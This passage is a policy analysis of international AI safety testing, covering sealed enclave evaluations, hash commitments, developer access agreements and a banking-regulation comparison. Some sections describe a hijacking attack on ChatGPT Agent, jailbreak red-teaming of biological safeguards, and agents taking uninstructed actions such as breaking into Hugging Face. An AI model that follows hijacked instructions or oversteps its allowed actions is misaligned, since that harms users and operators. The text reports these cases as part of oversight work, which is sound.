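Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4 percent of questions correctly on a general knowledge exam, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on the GPU. It did about as badly outside the enclave, so the enclave did not cause the drop. But an institute testing whether a model could help a poisoner would have tested a weaker model than the one people use.

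Google DeepMind announced the 2026 trial in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The trial used an Nvidia H100, a GPU with its own enclave features, and consisted of two tests of the same Google model. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before, and Singapore's institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers never saw the model's weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

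This was an advance, since both sides had something to lose. But the technical report gives no scores, number of prompts or running times. Its claim that enclaves slow computation by less than 5 percent comes from Nvidia, which makes the chip. Schnabl and colleagues had expected perhaps a fivefold overhead for a finished GPU version of their own system. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and an institute would need a published measurement to know how much to budget.

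Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, disclose three security gaps. First, Google's code for running the model used components that Google could not easily replace with public ones, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or limit it to the approved list. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Second, no one outside Google could rebuild the basic software and get the same hash, because building it required Google's private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

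Google thus owned the model, ran the data centre, and provided the service that confirmed that Google could not see inside the enclave. Researchers have found ways to break into enclaves without the chip manufacturer's help, so Trask and colleagues are too reassuring when they argue that a cloud company would have to conspire with the manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues list several, including side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from things like timing. Some attacks require physical access to the machine, which the owner of a data centre has. Singapore's institute would be better protected if the test ran in another company's data centre and a third party checked the attestation, although Google would then have to send its model there.

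Model size is another obstacle. The Gemini model fitted on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 of these chips just to store its weights at one byte each, and the chips would have to exchange data without leaking it. Trask and colleagues name this as their next goal. They think paperwork and code review are now a bigger bottleneck than computing. This is encouraging for a platform, because its members could agree on one contract and one set of reviewed software for every test. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and expects to use the results for voluntary standards.

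### Mathematics instead of trusted chips

Two cryptographic methods would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. Suppose the institutes of Canada, Japan and Kenya want to know the average of their scores for a model, but their agreements with the developer forbid them to reveal the individual scores. Each splits its score into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends the others away:

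| | Piece for Canada | Piece for Japan | Piece for Kenya | Secret score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's score | 15 | 90 | −43 | 62 |
| Japan's score | −20 | 31 | 59 | 70 |
| Kenya's score | 48 | −12 | 30 | 66 |
| **Sum of the pieces** | **43** | **109** | **46** | **198** |

Each institute announces only the sum of the pieces it holds. The three sums add up to 198, so the average score is 66. Japan has seen one piece of Canada's score, the 90. It can't learn anything about the score from that piece alone if Canada chose its pieces well.

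Adding hidden numbers takes little computation, but multiplying them requires the parties to exchange data. A language model mostly multiplies and adds, with roughly one multiplication per parameter for every token. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 19 quadrillion multiplications to produce the 12,000 AILuminate answers described above. Institutes could easily use the method to pool scores today, but running a large model this way would be much harder.

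A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing why it is true. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model produced a set of answers, while keeping the weights secret. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower but give no figure. If they were a thousand times slower than a GPU, the three-hour test would take about four months.

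So far, these proofs also protect only the developer's model, not the evaluator's test. Bucknall and colleagues examined two proposals for auditing with zero-knowledge proofs, and both assumed that the developer could see the whole test. The researchers knew of no cryptographic method for proving that a developer's service was not recording an evaluator's questions.

### Proving that a test has not changed

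One cryptographic tool is useful now and costs practically nothing. Suppose the Canadian institute reports that a model answered 62 percent of its secret questions about medicine doses correctly. The developer complains that the institute must have swapped in harder questions when it saw how well the model was doing. The institute can answer this if it made a commitment beforehand:

1. In March, before the test, it puts the 200 questions, the answers and the scoring script into one file and adds a long random string.
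2. It runs the file through SHA-256, a standard hash function, and publishes the resulting 64 characters.
3. In June, it tests the model and reports the 62 percent.
4. When the developer complains, it gives the file in confidence to the Japanese institute, which computes the hash again. If the 64 characters match those from March, nobody has changed the file.

The check works because even a tiny change to a file produces a completely different hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, or to work backwards from a hash to the file, so the developer learns nothing about the questions from the published hash. When the institute retires the test, it can publish the file so that anyone can check that the hashes match.

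Without the random string, a developer who suspected that the institute was using one of a thousand published tests could hash all thousand and look for a match. The institute can also hash each question separately, with a different random string for each, so that it can later reveal five questions without exposing the other 195.

A dishonest institute could commit to ten tests in March and reveal only the one with the result it wanted. Numbering the commitments and accounting for each one would prevent this. The hash also doesn't prove that the institute used the file in June. An enclave can help prove this. Schnabl and colleagues describe a system in which the enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result. They would publish this statement in a permanent public log.

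### What a sealed test cannot settle

Even in a perfect enclave, a test covers only the model that the developer puts there. The developer could later sell a different version, or change the instructions and safeguards around the same one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an identification number as an easy first step, but outsiders would have to trust the developer to assign the numbers honestly. Schnabl and colleagues propose a stronger solution, in which customers' questions also go to an enclave and every answer comes with proof that the audited model produced it. This would require the developer to run its whole service in enclaves.

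A developer can also choose which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite research finding that one developer privately tested 27 versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best score will be about 4 points too high from luck alone. A log that automatically recorded every test would reveal the other 26 tests.

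A test can run correctly in an enclave and still be a bad test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results meaningful outside the specific settings of a test. MLCommons likewise warns that doing well on its benchmark does not mean a model is safe. Secrecy can make errors such as a wrong answer key harder to catch, because fewer people see the test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, so that somebody checks their methods without publishing them.

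Secrecy also makes it harder for the developer to help. After an early audit of one of its models, Anthropic's staff realised that the auditors would have found more if the company had known their approach. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* similarly reports that long cooperation, at times with daily contact, uncovered more complex flaws. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give evaluators more information about the model. Evaluators would waste some time rediscovering what the company already knew, but would stay more independent. An institute could sensibly work closely with the developer to find flaws and use a sealed test for the score it publishes.

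Sealing a test of an agent could be dangerous. If the model starts attacking a real company, the developer's staff cannot raise the alarm because they cannot read the transcript. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would shut down if a model tried to alter its surroundings, because the hashes would no longer match. But the open internet connection in the tests with Irregular was part of the setup from the start, so an enclave would have confirmed that the faulty setup was running as approved. Protection would have to come from removing every outside connection, and from reviewers who notice if one remains.

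These methods cannot force a developer to participate. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators have little bargaining power, because a company that dislikes their terms can refuse. Enclaves weaken one excuse for refusing, since the company no longer has to hand its weights to the evaluator. But enclaves would have done little about the American request in September 2026 to keep new models from the British institute. That request was about national security, and a test score still reveals what a model can do even when its weights are hidden.

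## What a network can change without enforcement power

Developers can refuse an outside test without breaking any promise to the Network, or take the test and ignore the result. Sharing methods can still change what people do. A developer may fix a flaw after a private warning, buyers may react to a published score, legislators may copy a method, and a country that could not test models may learn how. Each of these changes would leave different evidence.

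| What changes | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A developer fixes a flaw before release | A dated report, a later change to the product, and a repeat of the attack that now fails | Both sides call the cooperation useful |
| Buyers, investors or journalists act on a published result | A decision that changed after publication and has no other likely cause | Wide press coverage |
| Laws, contracts or company policies adopt a shared method | Distinctive steps or wording that appeared first in the shared text | Similar general advice |
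| A country with little expertise learns to test | Its institute runs a test alone that it could not run before | Its officials attend meetings |

It also matters who did the work, because when the British institute finds a flaw under its own agreement with a developer, the Network may not have been involved.

### Access by agreement

The British and American institutes get early access to closed models through voluntary agreements. The American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before and after release, and joint research. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. By May the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that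 are still unreleased. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

The American institute also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI plan. The government, as well as companies, can therefore reopen the terms.

According to an article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, Britain's institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and has evaluated more than 30 models. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* adds xAI to the list, but gives details only for Microsoft. Microsoft and the institute will study how to test for dangerous abilities, whether safeguards work, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. Microsoft also plans to share testing priorities and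 methods with other institutes through the Network, a rare direct link between a company's agreement with one institute and the wider group.

### What the developer still decides

These agreements leave several decisions to the developer:

- **Which model.** It can submit the version it is about to sell and keep a stronger one for internal use.
- **When.** A test three months before release leaves time to retrain the model, while a test three days before leaves time for little more than a new filter.
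- **For how long.** A short test may miss abilities that a longer one would find.
- **What becomes public.** Confidentiality terms can prevent an institute from publishing what it found.

A few days of access can be too short for a thorough test. Suppose an institute has 200 hacking tasks and wants ten attempts at each. If every attempt takes two hours and the developer allows five at once, the test takes about 33 days. In three days, the institute could make only 180 attempts, enough to try 18 tasks ten times each or most of the tasks once.

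Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to certain models before any "trusted partner" outside the government receives them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the NSA sets the threshold for which models qualify and decides which have crossed it. The federation wants independent research centres to check those judgements.

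Developers can choose not to participate, and "up to 30 days" is a maximum. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported in August that the framework was complete, but the White House did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). If a company says it followed the framework, outsiders cannot check the claim against the text.

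### Flaws that developers fixed

The best-documented fixes date from 2025. That July, the American institute looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two software flaws but at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The combined attack could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. It worked about half the time, so an attacker who could make five independent attempts would have had about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

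OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This quick response to a specific report is good evidence that a private finding can change a product. However, the fix came after release, because the American team used its early access to learn how the system worked and attacked it after the public could use it.

The British institute's work on safeguards against biological weapons is a better example. From May 2025, the institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards, including those for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that defeat the safeguards across a wide range of forbidden questions. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week.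 After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute tried again.

The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI assessed each one and decided what to do about it. Some led to product changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforces its rules, and some to further training of the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

The CEPA article goes further, stating that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities before GPT-5's release and that OpenAI fixed all of them in time. OpenAI has not claimed this. Its account covers two products and says fixes followed from "some" of the reports, without giving a number or saying when it completed each fix. It is reasonable to conclude that British testing led to some fixes before GPT-5 came out, but not that OpenAI had fixed every vulnerability the institute found by then.

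OpenAI also reports that the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the testing, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they succeeded. This testing comes close to the repeated attack that would count as good evidence, but OpenAI is reporting on its own product.

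It is harder to tell how many of the flaws OpenAI would have found without help. Its other testing of biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours. If both teams kept lists, a method biologists use to count fish could give a rough answer. Suppose the developer's team finds 20 flaws and the institute finds 12, with 4 on both lists. The institute has added 8. It found a fifth of the developer's flaws (4 of 20), so its 12 are probably about a fifth of all the flaws, which would make the total 60. The two teams have found 28, leaving about 32 undiscovered. This is probably an underestimate, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first.

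The Network had no known role in any of these fixes. The institutes worked under their own agreements, with access that most other members don't have. The pilot exercise also used a model that anyone could download, so a fix by the developer would not have changed copies that people had already downloaded.

### Published results and who acts on them

The British evaluation of Claude Mythos in April 2026 shows that a published result can reach governments quickly. The institute published it within a week, and many countries then wanted to learn from its work. But Anthropic had already decided that the model was too dangerous for general release, so journalists and ministers had reason to worry before they read the evaluation. The effect of publishing a result would be clearer if an institute contradicted a developer's reassuring claims and large customers then cancelled their contracts.

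The Network's own results can hardly affect buyers, because the second and third joint exercises did not link their scores to named models. A hospital choosing between two chatbots, for example, cannot use those scores to judge either one.

Naming the models could also influence buyers in the wrong direction. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American institute. (The institute changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) The questions are "dual-use", meaning an answer could help someone make either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. Models usually answered even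 when they recognised that a question was dual-use.

Publishing the score alone could increase sales of the most worrying model. A chemical company might take a score of 67 percent as a recommendation, even if a security official would read it as a warning, because the model that would help a poisoner most may also be the best assistant for the company's chemists. Buyers would also need to know how well the model distinguishes legitimate requests from dangerous ones.

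The American institute has become less useful to anyone who wants such results. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular systems, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

### Methods that turn up in rules

Copying a shared method into rules could be the most lasting way to influence developers, because a law can require what the Network only recommends. But it is easy to assume that a rule was copied from the Network when it wasn't. The Network's best practice document and the draft American guide both recommend comparability and similarity to real use, so a hospital that put those two principles into a purchasing contract might have taken them from either text, or from common sense. The Network would be a more likely source if the contract required testers to divide their items into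 the same exploratory, tuning and evaluation sets as the Network does, provided the American draft doesn't contain the same advice.

The document has existed only since July 2026, so legislators have had little time to use it. The EU's Code of Practice came out a year earlier, so it can't be based on the document. The lack of a clear case so far is therefore only weak evidence that the method doesn't spread.

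Individual members can write texts that others may copy. On 16 October 2026, the American institute and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes a definition that legislators could use. A "control incident" occurs when agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

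This definition doesn't require an injury, so it would cover incidents that state reporting laws leave out. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would very probably qualify. The hijacking of ChatGPT Agent would not, because the American agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker's hidden command caused it. A legislator who copied the definition would need a separate rule for hijacked agents.

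If California or the EU adopted the definition, the Network would deserve credit only if its meetings had helped spread it. Minutes or published comments from other members could show this, but a shared date and a similar idea would not be enough.

### Learning to test by taking part

More members ran models in each successive joint exercise, and eight of the ten have now done so at least once. Australia ran models before it had its own institute, which suggests that a government can build some practical ability through the Network.

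But Australia, France, Japan and South Korea already had strong universities and could pay for experts, so they might have learned just as quickly without the network. Kenya is a better test of whether the network helps a country with little expertise. So far its team has only written tasks and judged responses. These skills are useful, but they aren't enough to test a model without help.

To measure this kind of progress in medical laboratories, an outside body sends them all the same blood sample, whose contents it already knows, and compares their results. The Network could similarly give its members a model in which one institute had planted ten flaws. If the Kenyan team found three of them this year and seven of ten new ones the next, it would have clearly improved. Members would also learn whether the well-known institutes are as good as they are thought to be, which might make some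 of them hesitate to take part.

### How banking supervisors get their standards into law

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has more influence than any other network of this kind. The central bank governors of the G10, a group of ten leading economies, founded it in 1974 after the failure of the German bank Herstatt caused losses abroad. Its members are now 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Under its charter, the Committee has no authority over states and its decisions have no legal force, but its standards shape banking law around the world.

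The Basel Committee's first major standard, from 1988, required internationally active banks to have capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is the money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. An ordinary company loan counted in full and a home mortgage counted at half, so a bank needed $8 million in capital for $100 million in company loans but only $4 million for $100 million in mortgages. The Committee's members then had the standard written into national rules, and many other countries adopted it too.

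Friendly discussion helped produce the standard, but so did two countries' control over important markets, which helped them persuade a larger group. In January 1987, the United States and Britain agreed on common capital rules, and banks from other countries faced the prospect of having to meet them to do business in New York and London. This gave Japan, whose banks were growing fast with relatively little capital, a strong reason to negotiate.

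Basel Committee members have reviewed one another's banking rules since 2012. A team from other jurisdictions compares a member's rules with the Basel standard and publishes a grade: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. In 2014 the EU was graded materially non-compliant, partly because its law exempted banks from holding capital against some risks in derivatives contracts. EU legislators kept the exemption when they revised the law ten years later. Peer review can make a departure from the standard public and embarrassing, but even in banking it does not make a government correct it.

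The Committee has also run its own version of a joint testing exercise, in which 32 large banks assessed the risk of the same hypothetical loans. In the results, published in 2013, differences in method could move a 10 percent capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction. The Committee responded in 2017 by setting a floor. A bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of a standard formula's result. If the bank's model gives $60 billion and the formula gives $100 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion, which raises its minimum capital from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion.

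Supporters of the Network might hope for this kind of development, because a comparison of methods led to a standard and then to national laws. AI testing lacks most of the conditions that made this possible.

| Condition | Banking | AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Members have legal power at home | Yes, over banks | Only the EU's AI Office clearly has it |
| Members can see what they need | Supervisors can demand a bank's records | Most institutes need the developer's consent |
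| There is a common measure | Capital divided by risk-weighted assets | No agreed score for danger |
| Members have promised to adopt the standards | Yes, in the Committee's charter | No |
| Members review one another | Yes, with published grades | No |
| Refusing has a cost | Foreign supervisors and trading partners may object | Little, except perhaps in the EU |

The common measure would be the hardest part to supply. Capital ratios are imperfect, as the 2013 study found, but bank supervisors at least agree on what counts as a loss. AI institutes would have to compare a model's skill at hacking with its knowledge of viruses and its tendency to deceive people, and there is no common unit for all three. They could set a separate threshold for each danger, but they would first have to agree on how test scores relate to real harm.

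Peer review would be much easier. The Network could ask a Japanese and a Canadian tester to check whether a published Australian evaluation states its purpose, reports its uncertainty and can be repeated. The review would need no new law and no access to an unreleased model. At first it would judge only the quality of the tests, not the safety of the models. But members could no longer agree to the eight points and then ignore them unnoticed.

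Basel also shows why adoption should not be treated as success. Governments had widely adopted the Committee's standards before the 2008 financial crisis, and the crisis still happened. The Network could likewise be influential enough that every country copied its methods into law, and those methods could still fail to detect dangerous models.

### Refusals and ignored findings

An institute that depends on permission may not get the model it most needs to test. The American request in September 2026 to withhold models from the British institute showed how quickly access can become uncertain. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that nobody has to inform Parliament or the public when a developer declines to give the British institute early access. He gives the institute his lowest rating, "failing", for its ability to correct or stop a dangerous model.

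Disputes can also arise over whether a company has kept a promise to cooperate. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reports that civil society groups were concerned that Google DeepMind's new way of releasing models failed to meet its public commitments. A promise to allow tests before release is unclear unless it defines "release". If customers can use an "experimental" version in March and the official launch follows in June, a company might claim that a test in May took place before release.

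The Network could reduce this uncertainty with a public register. For each request, an institute would enter the model, the date it asked for access, the date it received access and the date of first public use. It would not have to publish scores or trade secrets. A blank in the access column would not prove bad faith, since the institute might have asked too late, but a company with ten blanks would face pressure to explain them. Developers might refuse to sign agreements that allow such entries, so institutes would have to introduce the register together.

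A developer may receive a finding and still change nothing. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that reviewing a model without any consequence is not meaningful oversight. Similarly, about 400 scientists called voluntary industry commitments insufficient in October, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Hatheway is right that a reviewer without authority cannot protect the public from a determined company. But a review can lead a developer to fix problems even without a penalty, as it did with ChatGPT Agent.

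Those repairs were far less disruptive for OpenAI than a delayed launch would have been, and they protected its own customers. The British findings also led to improvements that OpenAI could make without changing its release plans. A company has the most reason to listen in cases like these. They do not show what it would do if an institute concluded that no available safeguard was adequate and that the model should stay unreleased. Evidence of that would have to come from a case where complying required a major sacrifice, such as a developer postponing a launch by several months because of an outside finding.

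Testers outside government also depend on developers' goodwill. The Associated Press notes that developers have promoted independent evaluation firms but can limit their access and choose to do without their evaluations. Hatheway reports that METR receives computing credits from the developers it works with. She proposes a network of research institutes with stable funding from governments and philanthropists. The institutes would then not have to rely on developers for resources, but they would still need the developers' permission to test a closed model before release.

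The British institute has tried to earn goodwill through expertise. CEPA credits its success partly to staff from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, who helped build trust with companies. The same trust could make testers reluctant to publish something damaging about former colleagues. (The article's author is herself a Google policy fellow, a further example of how closely this field is connected.)

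### A pledge that Anthropic rewrote

A company can abandon a safety rule even after testers have built their work around it. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic linked dangerous abilities to required safeguards and promised to pause training more capable models if it could not put those safeguards in place. In principle, an outside test that found such an ability could have triggered a pause.

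Anthropic has revised the policy several times. Rost notes that outside observers thought a May 2025 revision weakened several commitments, and that no external body could object or demand reasons. In February 2026 the company completely rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans for improving safety and on risk reports.

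The change has a reasonable defence. If Anthropic stopped alone, a less careful company might release an equally dangerous model a few months later, with weaker safeguards. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. A company that openly says it will not pause alone may also be more honest than one that makes a promise it expects to break.

But the condition could excuse almost every company from pausing. If two leading companies adopted the same clause and were about level, neither would have a significant lead, so neither would have to pause. Each company must also estimate how good its rivals' unreleased models are, and it can usually find a reason to think they are close. Institutes that test several developers' models could make a better estimate, but their confidentiality agreements would probably prevent them from sharing it.

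Governments can weaken their commitments too, as the EU did with its exemption for derivatives. But changing a law usually requires a public proposal and a vote, while Anthropic could change its policy without anyone being able to prevent it. Reviewing such policies isn't among the Network's tasks, but it could at least archive each version and describe the differences, so that a developer's partners would notice when a test no longer had the consequence they expected.

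### Whether the United States withdrew

Members of a voluntary network can also lose interest. Rost writes that the Network "has frayed as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments" and that it coordinates increasingly in name only, though American and British government pages give a different impression.

The American institute helped lead the pilot exercise in November 2024, but it did not lead or run models in either of the two 2025 exercises. The United States thus seems to have given up its practical role in joint testing at about the time the Trump administration took office, though there is no published explanation.

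The United States remained in the Network. In December 2025 the American institute hosted the other members in San Diego. Two months later, NIST announced that it would continue to argue for American interests and rigorous measurement in the Network's discussions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute still listed the United States as a member, although that doesn't prove American officials attended the meeting in Seoul.

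The United States stopped running joint tests but kept attending and helping to shape the guidance. The phrase "withdrew from commitments" is also too strong, because the founding statement never committed members to joint testing. Rost's claim that coordination had become nominal is hard to reconcile with the July 2025 exercise, in which twice as many members ran models as in the American-led pilot.

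There is better evidence that the American institute has become weaker. The Associated Press reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST has filled in since. The institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

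In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from the institute. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and funding.

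The American institute has stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular models, but its incident practices and its work on DualChem both became public in the autumn, so the Associated Press's statement that it has stopped publishing its research is too broad. The other nine members can use the incident practices whether or not American officials attend the next meeting. They cannot replace the missing reports as easily, because the American institute has tested models that most of them have never had access to.
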